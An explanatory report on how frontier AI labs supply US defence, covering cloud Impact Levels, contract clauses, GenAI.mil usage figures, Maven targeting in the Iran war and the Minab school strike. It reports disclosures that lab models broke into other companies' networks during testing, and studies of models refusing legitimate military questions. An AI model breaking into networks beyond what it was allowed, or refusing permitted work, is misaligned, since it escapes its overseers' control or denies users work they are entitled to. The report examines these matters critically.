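# How Frontier AI Labs Supply the United States and Its Allies for Defence and National Security

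## How a government buys and runs a frontier AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that train them, the frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Since 2024 they have become suppliers to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War), to intelligence agencies and to the governments of American allies. Some of their models now run on classified networks, which are government networks separate from the public internet and approved for secret information.

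Governments mostly hope to save time. Staff officers spend much of the day drafting, summarising and reformatting documents, which a language model can do in seconds. Intelligence agencies collect more reports, recordings and images than their analysts can read, and logistics staff have to reconcile parts, fuel and transport records from mismatched systems. The aims for operational planning are more ambitious. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Pentagon's plan for a network of AI agents that would help with campaign planning and battle management. The budget request covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) would bring the military's command software together in a single interface. Cyber defenders want to find the flaws in their own software before an attacker does. The *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025), from the Pentagon's chief information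 officer, repeats a British judgement from 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years.

US allies belong to overlapping groups. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence more closely than any other set of countries. NATO has 32 members in North America and Europe. In Asia the United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand. Most of these countries have no frontier lab, so they depend on American companies and on the US government's decisions about export controls.

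### From the analyst's screen to the model and back

Suppose an analyst at a US military command has forty reports on fuel deliveries to a foreign port and wants a summary that lists where they contradict each other. There are several ways the command could have bought the model that writes it.

An agency can contract directly with the lab, which supplies the model and often the application around it. Anthropic had a contract of this kind with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. An agency can also order the model from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, which rents out computing power and offers labs' models alongside it. Or it can buy finished software from an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into its own product. Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's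 *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). These routes often overlap, since an integrator usually rents its computing power from a cloud provider.

The request starts on a government machine, where the analyst logs in with an identity card. At this point the agency can read everything and its administrators can close the account, no matter how the agency bought the model.

Next the request leaves the military network for the cloud. For sensitive unclassified work, it passes through a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and intrusion detectors that the Pentagon controls and can close. Secret traffic travels over private connections to the military's separate Secret network. The access point protects the military network from the cloud, but the DoD CIO guide warns that it does not protect the application in the cloud, so the agency has to secure that itself.

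The application then assembles the model's input. It fetches the forty reports, checks that the analyst has permission to read them, and adds standing instructions about format and tone. When an integrator supplies the application, the integrator's system handles both the request and the reports. At this stage it can block the request or send it to a different lab's model without the analyst noticing much.

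Finally the text reaches the computers that run the model. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen text, may stop the request before the main model processes it, or the main model may refuse it because the lab trained it to decline certain things. The machine has to hold the text in readable form while it works, so only access controls, clearances and contract terms, not encryption in transit, protect the request from whoever administers the machine. The summary may pass through another classifier before it returns to the analyst through the application, which can log it. The analyst still has to check the summary against the reports.

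The table gives the usual arrangement for each route, though contracts vary. Google is both a lab and a cloud provider, so the first two rows can merge for its Gemini models.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who outside government could read the request | Who outside government can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, lab's own servers | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider's administrators; the lab if the contract gives it access | The provider; the lab, by withdrawing the model |
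| Integrator | Usually a cloud provider working under the integrator | The integrator and the provider's administrators | The integrator, the provider or the lab |
| Government holds the weights on its own machines | The government | Nobody, unless the government lets them in | Nobody |

In the last row, the government runs the model's weights on its own machines. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The lab cannot read the government's requests, add a new classifier or switch anything off. It can still go to court over a breach of the licence or withhold the next version, which matters a good deal because models become outdated within months. The government can retrain the model to remove refusals it dislikes, but it has to find the chips, engineers and security fixes itself. It can get weights by downloading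 an open-weight model, which the developer has published for anyone to run, or by negotiating for a copy of a closed one.

Classified clouds fall somewhere in between. A cloud company stores the weights on machines that it operates but reserves for the government, and the lab's own staff often can't access them. Whether the lab can still shut off the model in practice depends on how updates are delivered and what the contract lets the lab withdraw. A buyer worried about a shutoff can keep several suppliers. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

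The cloud route already has a large contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on it in December 2022. In September 2026 the Pentagon began seeking bids for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*. An earlier draft of the request asked the big cloud companies for AI services at every classification level. It also described separate tiers for software vendors and small firms, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). Those tiers might let a lab without its own data centres sell directly through the successor's marketplace.

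### Security authorisation and Impact Levels

Before the analyst's reports can go onto a commercial cloud, officials have to decide that it is secure enough. The rules are in the *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks.

Assessors first examine the cloud service, reusing the file from FedRAMP, the US government's general approval programme for cloud services, where possible, and DISA grants a "provisional authorization". Then an official responsible for the particular military system reviews the risk to that system's data and signs an authority to operate. Each provisional authorization covers a single service, not everything the company sells. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), a Pentagon list of approved services, lists Amazon's unclassified government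 cloud and its Secret region separately, and the Secret entry covers only basic computing infrastructure.

Software that runs on an approved cloud still needs its own approval, so a lab cannot simply put its model on Amazon's Secret region and start selling. If the underlying cloud loses its authorization, the services built on it may lose theirs, and the lead contractor is responsible for every subcontractor. DISA calls revocation "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the company first, but the government can still revoke a commercial cloud service's authorization, whichever company signed the contract. The assessment covers the security of the hosting, not whether the model's summary of forty fuel reports is any good.

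The authorization is for a particular Impact Level (IL), the Pentagon's rating of how sensitive the data on a cloud service may be. The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much damage would result if someone leaked, altered or blocked it. The scale once had six levels, but the Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them, according to *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (Rice, 2018), a DISA briefing for contractors. The last column below comes from that briefing, and the rest comes mainly from the 2025 guide.

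| Level | Information | Connection | Separation and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified | Public internet | Shared with ordinary customers |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified: not secret, but restricted by law or policy | The military's unclassified network, through an access point | Strong virtual separation between customers |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 | Hardware physically separate from non-federal systems |
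| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | The military's Secret network | Dedicated hardware in cleared facilities; US citizens with Secret clearance |

A soldier may therefore be able to use a model for one task but not for another. Gemini for Government, a version of Google's assistant, was approved for controlled unclassified information when it arrived on the Pentagon's staff platform, according to a notice from Joint Base San Antonio in Texas. If the fuel reports were Secret, the analyst would need a different deployment of the model on a different network.

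The table does not include "IL7", although the term is now common. In May 2026 the War Department announced in a press release that eight companies would deploy their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks, but it did not define either level. Breaking Defense described IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", but *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) says that both levels handle information up to Secret.

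The DISA guide rules out Martin's reading. IL6 already covers everything up to Secret, and other Pentagon policies cover work above Secret, so the published scale has no seventh level. The guide once had a section on services "Beyond Level 6", which DISA deleted in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

Contracts follow the same pattern. Amazon's 2022 cloud contract, issued by Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), a Pentagon contracting office, gives level numbers for unclassified and Secret services but identifies Top Secret services only by name (WHS, *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items*, 2022). The 2026 solicitation also covers Top Secret but lists only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Officials do seem to use "IL7" informally, since a contract notice from May 2026 is titled *TS/IL7 Classified Environment ICAM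 Support* (2026), where TS stands for Top Secret. IL7 is best read as shorthand for Top Secret systems, which are approved under other rules. Amazon's Top Secret cloud, for instance, is accredited under a directive of the Director of National Intelligence, according to AWS. IL7 therefore has no public checklist of company requirements like the one for IL6.

The scale is also specific to the United States, so an ally that buys the same model has to approve it under its own classification system, even if the Pentagon has already cleared it.

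### Usage policies, safeguards and contract clauses

Authorisation determines where a model may run, but not what people may do with it there. There are different ways of limiting use, and accounts of the disputes between labs and governments often confuse them.

A usage policy is a lab's written rules on what customers may do with its models. The lab can write and change these rules without anyone else's agreement. The policy does not itself block requests, so enforcement depends on the lab detecting violations and being willing to act on them, for example by closing an account. A lab that cannot see into a classified network may never learn of a violation there.

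Safeguards are the technical controls applied to the analyst's request, namely refusal training and classifiers. They take effect immediately, regardless of what the paperwork permits. A classifier built to block the public's questions about explosives may well block a bomb-disposal team's questions too. Labs can supply government versions with fewer refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals out.

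A contract clause is a term that both sides have agreed to and a court can enforce. It can incorporate the lab's usage policy, make exceptions to it or replace it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government may use the model for anything the law permits, and the lab sets no further limits.

Suppose the analyst now asks for a ranked list of targets at the port. If the usage policy forbids this but the contract allows it, the contract will normally prevail between the two parties, though the model may still refuse because nobody has changed its training. The model may also produce the list when the contract forbids it. If a clause leaves safeguards in place, they can frustrate a government that thought it had bought unrestricted use. Without safeguards, the lab has to rely on the customer's word.

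Supporters of "all lawful uses" argue that elected governments and courts should decide how a military acts, and that commanders cannot plan operations if a vendor can veto them. Labs that want limits say that the law was written for older tools, and that they know better than the customer where their models fail. Both arguments have some force, but the labs' argument is stronger on reliability, which they can test, than on which military operations are right.

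### From Project Maven to early 2025

The labs have only recently become willing to supply defence. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. That June the company said it would not renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The project continued without Google, and the Maven Smart System, the command software that Palantir supplies, is named after it.

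OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed that blanket ban, saying it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence, but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Anthropic instead made contractual exceptions to its usage policy, announced in June 2024, that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The policy's restrictions on weapons and disinformation stayed in place.

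Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and extended it to the other Five Eyes countries. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off.

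Google followed in February 2025, when it removed from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself.

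## GenAI.mil: AI assistants for the whole US defence workforce

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the CDAO (2025), the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a job, such as looking up records and then filling in a form.

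The combined $800 million is a ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreements, not an amount it has paid or promised to pay. When OpenAI's award appeared in the Pentagon's daily contract notices in June 2025, the government had committed just under $2 million, about 1% of that award's ceiling. It can add money as the work proceeds, so the final amount may be far larger.

The contracts were "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows the Pentagon to use for prototypes outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. Officials can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix in advance, and if a prototype works, they can often award a production deal without another competition. The process is quick and suits companies that have never sold to the military, but outsiders see less of how the government picked its suppliers and what it agreed with them.

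Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the labs had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The prototypes later became the basis for tools on classified networks.

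All four agreements also provide for information sharing. The labs receive briefings on missions and threats, and they give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy. They also agreed to run exercises to forecast the dangers their next models might pose.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected mainly to the forecasting. She sees a conflict of interest when companies report on the risks of their own products. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

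The Pentagon justifies the exercises by arguing that lab staff know what is coming next and that their forecasts can help it "avoid strategic surprise". That seems right for unfinished models, which nobody outside the lab can test. Khlaaf's objection is stronger if the forecasts replace independent testing, and officials have said little about what testing they do. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said plainly whether they were working with the four companies to understand how the companies test their models.

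### "Minimal refusal rates"

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the papers caused its own dispute. In an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003, the Pentagon asked for a version of the company's technology with such rates, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

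OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the released file appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the file was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer, and later said the file "was not the final version". A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract.

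Both parties to the contract now give the same account, which is some evidence for it, although both would also find the phrase embarrassing. Releasing the signed contract would settle the matter. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals.

Safeguards designed for the public can block an army medic's question about nerve agents, which delays the medic. Users also can't predict which wording will trigger a refusal, so they can't safely make plans that depend on the tool.

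How often models refuse depends heavily on the questions. The highest figures come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put these to 31 public models. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model classified each flagged reply as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

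Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60.3%, while xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus each refused 45.1%. DeepSeek R1, from China, answered more of the questions than any other public model, but only two-thirds of them. OpenAI's high refusal rate might explain why the phrase appeared in its paperwork, though the Pentagon may have wanted the same from the other labs.

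*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation, including one about when an attack that will kill civilians may go ahead. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Refusals tended to follow words such as "engage" or "hostile intent", even when the question was about how to obey the rules. Wrong answers were more common than refusals, with the best models averaging 95.4% correct and the weakest 81.1%.

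Both results are credible, but neither shows how often models refuse ordinary military work. FitzGerald and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and their employer, EdgeRunner AI, builds military models, so it benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to keep out violent wording, which lowers the refusal rate. Both teams also tested public models rather than the versions that labs adapt for government. Refusals may be common for a special forces planner, but a clerk reconciling supply records will probably never see one.

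There is also a case for keeping some refusals. A request may come from a stolen account or from an official asking for something illegal, and a refusal may be the only check that works at that moment. A commander who wants the model to stop refusing lawful questions has a good argument, but the phrase "minimal refusal rates" covers correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

### The platform and its models

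Most defence staff use frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened on 9 December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in an email to the whole workforce, promising "a giant step toward mass AI adoption", as quoted by Joint Base San Antonio. Posters around the Pentagon urged people to log in. At launch, the site offered only one model, Google's Gemini for Government.

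The military already had chatbots, including NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024, and CamoGPT, which the Army built. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT by the time the Pentagon closed it to make way for GenAI.mil. Some of them thought the change was a step backwards. One defence official said NIPRGPT could do more than the early GenAI.mil tools, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

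DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that five of the six branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform by early February 2026. The Navy and Marine Corps went furthest, with a January memorandum that made it their required platform for generative AI on controlled unclassified information and set a 30 April deadline for commands to move to it.

Adding more labs took longer than planned. Officials signed an agreement for xAI's Grok in December 2025 and announced ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, but neither was available until 31 August. Vincent (2026) writes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Claude was also due to join, until the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on its use. The platform was meant to prevent dependence on one vendor, but it offered only Google's models for almost nine months.

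Much of the delay came from security work. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called the process "arduous". Engineers had to find computing power, set up an environment separate from the commercial ChatGPT and keep track of what each user was allowed to see. While DISA built that environment, the National Security Agency looked for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. The new models are approved for Impact Level 5.

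OpenAI hesitated for a different reason. The Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for "all lawful uses", and *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept that. The clause matters less on GenAI.mil than on classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called it "hardly relevant for unclassified work". OpenAI and Pentagon officials both told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat anyway because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power.

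Staff mostly use GenAI.mil for paperwork. They can upload documents and ask questions about them, search the web and generate longer research reports, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). An Army contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas uses it for contract work. OpenAI suggested that logistics staff could use ChatGPT to draft transport requests or reconcile supply and maintenance updates. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defence policy, onto the platform. One defence official prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing.

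Users can also build agents. The simplest kind is a saved set of instructions and reference files that lets the model handle a recurring task the same way each time. ChatGPT's version, custom GPTs, can help with jobs such as filling in travel forms. In July 2026 an Air Force captain was teaching sailors at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii to build agents. Staff deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the first six months, according to a CDAO notice from June 2026. That shows a lot of experimenting, but the CDAO did not say how many of the agents were used more than once.

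### How many people use it

The Pentagon has published user figures every month or two, and news outlets have often treated them as interchangeable. The Pentagon's Emil Michael compared 1.5 million users in June 2026 with 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The newest figure, more than 2 million users in one week, came from the Pentagon's top AI officer in September (Graham, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Users | What the figure counts | Reported by |
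|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.1 million | Unique users since launch | Breaking Defense |
| April | 1.2 million | "Discrete" users | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users; also 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
| June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" the platform | CDAO |
| August | 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | Military Times |
| September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

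Until September these user counts were running totals, so someone who tried the site once in December counted the same as someone who used it every morning. The May figures suggest that use was light. People sent 57 million prompts in five and a half months, and with 1.3 million users that averages about 44 each, or roughly two a week, though no doubt some sent hundreds and many sent one or two.

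The June total of 1.5 million users appears to be cumulative, although The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described it as daily users. The same arithmetic rules out that many daily users, because 1.5 million people sending one prompt a day would have reached 57 million prompts in 38 days.

Michael's starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. NIPRGPT alone had 700,000 users before it closed, so people at the Pentagon were already using AI before December 2025. The 80,000 may count people active at one time and the 700,000 everyone who ever logged in, but then the 80,000 shouldn't be compared with a cumulative 1.5 million.

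The September figure is much stronger evidence of regular use. Two million people is about two-thirds of the workforce of roughly 3 million. Unless the Pentagon changed its counting method, at least 300,000 people used the platform for the first time in the three and a half weeks after the August count. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted them. However, the weekly figure counts people who opened the tool, including some who were ordered to do so.

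### Whether it saves time

The most detailed claim of a benefit comes from testimony to Congress in May 2026. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in US Southern Command's area, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. Military Times (2026) reported that nine writers finished it in six weeks, and that the work would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months.

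The result is plausible because an operations order has many annexes that repeat and reformat the same information. But it is a single example, chosen by the organisation that runs the platform. No second team wrote the same order without AI, and the account leaves out how many errors reviewers found and whether the exercise went better or worse. A small team with a tight deadline might have beaten the traditional schedule with ordinary software.

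Michael also said AI had cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 staff hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each report took 195 fewer hours, the total saving would be about 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 130 full-time staff. That is useful but tiny for a workforce of 3 million, and it assumes the five hours include checking the facts. Congress uses these reports to oversee the military, and sending one that nobody has read closely is worse for oversight than sending it late.

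The CDAO claims more broadly that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days", but doesn't say which tasks or how it measured the time saved. The Pentagon could run a convincing test without much difficulty by giving the same assignment to similar teams with and without the platform, then having reviewers who don't know which teams used it score the results and count the mistakes. It is unusually well placed to do this because so many of its offices do nearly identical paperwork.

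Neither the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) nor the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, seems to have published an audit of GenAI.mil yet. On 29 June 2026, the inspector general opened a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2026) lists a classified report on Maven among the earlier work and says the office may still revise the evaluation's objective. The evaluation could cover GenAI.mil, but the announcement does not say whether it will.

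GenAI.mil also has no public error rate. Breaking Defense reported in February a claim that the site had had no downtime or major technical glitches, but a site can run perfectly while its models produce false summaries. An expert quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that such systems "can be quite unreliable" and that users may trust them too much. That risk probably grows as people get used to the tool and check its output less.

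OpenAI says that information on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and that it does not train its public or commercial models on that information. The Navy also bans personally identifiable and health information from the platform, even though the platform is cleared for other controlled data. The ban limits the damage from a leak but rules out using the platform for much everyday administration. For example, a sailor who wants help with a travel form has to leave out the traveller's personal details.

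## The Maven Smart System: language models in US military operations

US commanders use the Maven Smart System to follow a battle, choose targets and assign weapons to them. It runs on classified networks, whereas GenAI.mil is mostly for unclassified paperwork. Palantir builds the system on its own data platform and connects other companies' models to it, including those of the frontier labs.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A year later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that it had more than 50,000. By September the number had passed 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that month that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. NATO has its own version. In March 2026, Deputy Defense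 Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

### From sensor data to a strike

Much of the public detail about how Maven works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents.

Maven first gathers data from many sources and puts it on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. It has added more since. Before Maven, analysts consulted these sources on separate screens, or even on printouts from different rooms.

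Image-recognition models then search the pictures. Engineers train these models on labelled images only to find objects and classify them by type. Here the model draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Project Maven began with this technology, which needs no language model.

To decide whether to propose the launcher as a target, the analyst next has to find out what the warehouse is, who uses it and whether civilians are nearby. Some targets come instead from existing databases of fixed sites, such as bases and bunkers, which intelligence agencies keep, sometimes for years.

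Language models help mainly at this stage. An analyst can ask in plain English which launchers have moved since Tuesday, or have the model summarise the reports on the warehouse. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. However, the model works from labels and reports from other systems and people, so if the image software mistook a lorry for a launcher, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

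A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike. A person picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result on video. In the Iran war, Maven also proposed attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which reports on a talk by Stanley.

Public accounts disagree about how much of the target list a language model produces. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets" on the first day of the Iran war. In CSIS's account, image recognition finds the objects and the language model helps people interpret them. Both could be true if Claude suggested targets by ranking existing detections and database entries, without discovering any new ones.

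### Claude's route onto classified networks

Claude reached these networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. In November 2024 the two companies and Anthropic announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Palantir's software. Amazon supplied the cloud, and the environment was already approved for Impact Level 6, so Anthropic did not have to build and certify its own classified system. Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks.

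The model changed in June 2025, when Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers working in classified environments. The company said these models refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. The lower refusal rate makes sense because intelligence analysts routinely handle secret documents.

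Claude Gov had looser safeguards, but Anthropic's contract terms still restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Neither restriction covered helping an officer plan a strike.

### Venezuela and Iran

The first operation publicly linked to Claude was the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, by US forces in January 2026. News outlets reported the following month that the military had used Claude, and CSIS says it did so through a Palantir system. The reports did not specify which system it was or what Claude did. Its role could have ranged from translating messages to helping plan the raid. The reports added to a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, after which the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven.

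That removal took months, so Claude was still in Maven when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon called the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. By mid-May the total was "upwards of 13,000", according to Stanley.

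Grok's part in the war became public through a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi that power its data centres. The government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration from Stanley about the military's need for Grok. The Justice Department's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) says that Grok, used through Maven, enabled US forces to use "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours.

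The declaration, as quoted by The Debrief (2026), says instead that "MSS frontier workflows" enabled the strikes, and calls the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. MSS is Maven, and "frontier workflows" could cover any frontier model connected to it. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) places the 96 hours in the first four days of combat. But CSIS, writing after the war had begun, said that Claude had powered Maven's language features "to date" and that it was unclear which other labs' models would be added.

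If both dates are right, Claude probably did at least some of the work that the government's lawyers credited to Grok. The lawyers had a reason to emphasise Grok, since they were arguing that a threat to xAI's electricity was a threat to national security. Stanley did not explain how operators had used Grok. The passages quoted by The Debrief do not support its claim that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles.

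### Twenty-one targets an hour

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of about 21 an hour, or one every 2.9 minutes. The rate was higher on the first day, at about 42 an hour.

Each target could have received more than the three minutes of human attention these figures might suggest, because many people can review targets at the same time. If 20 people were on duty at all times, they would have had 1,920 working hours in total, or about 58 minutes per target. Central Command may well have assigned far more than 20 people. Staff could also have prepared many of the targets months or years before the war, in which case most of the review took place before the 96 hours began.

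No one person could have carefully reviewed every target at that rate. An officer approving all 2,000 without sleeping would have had under three minutes for each. Commanders must therefore have delegated approvals or given them in batches, and the quality of review depended on how many people checked the targets and what information they had. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

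Its general claims about speed don't supply the missing information. Stanley told Congress in one passage that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". These may refer to different stages of the work, but he did not define either. Seconds might be enough to match a target with an aircraft, but they are not enough for a person to judge how many civilians a strike might kill.

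The volume of text raises a similar problem. Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of text) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, according to Stanley's declaration, as reported by C4ISRNET. He estimates that two billion tokens equal about 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages. Divided among the 50,000 users he had reported a month earlier, that is around 30,000 words per user per day, more than anyone could check by hand. Most of this text is presumably input to the models rather than their output. An officer who sees only a summary of it can check the points it contains but will not notice any omissions.

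### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified victims by name, reconstructed family trees, and counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

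The US military was attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard next to the school, whose building had once belonged to the base. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

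In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, but did so in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources believed this had contributed directly to the strike.

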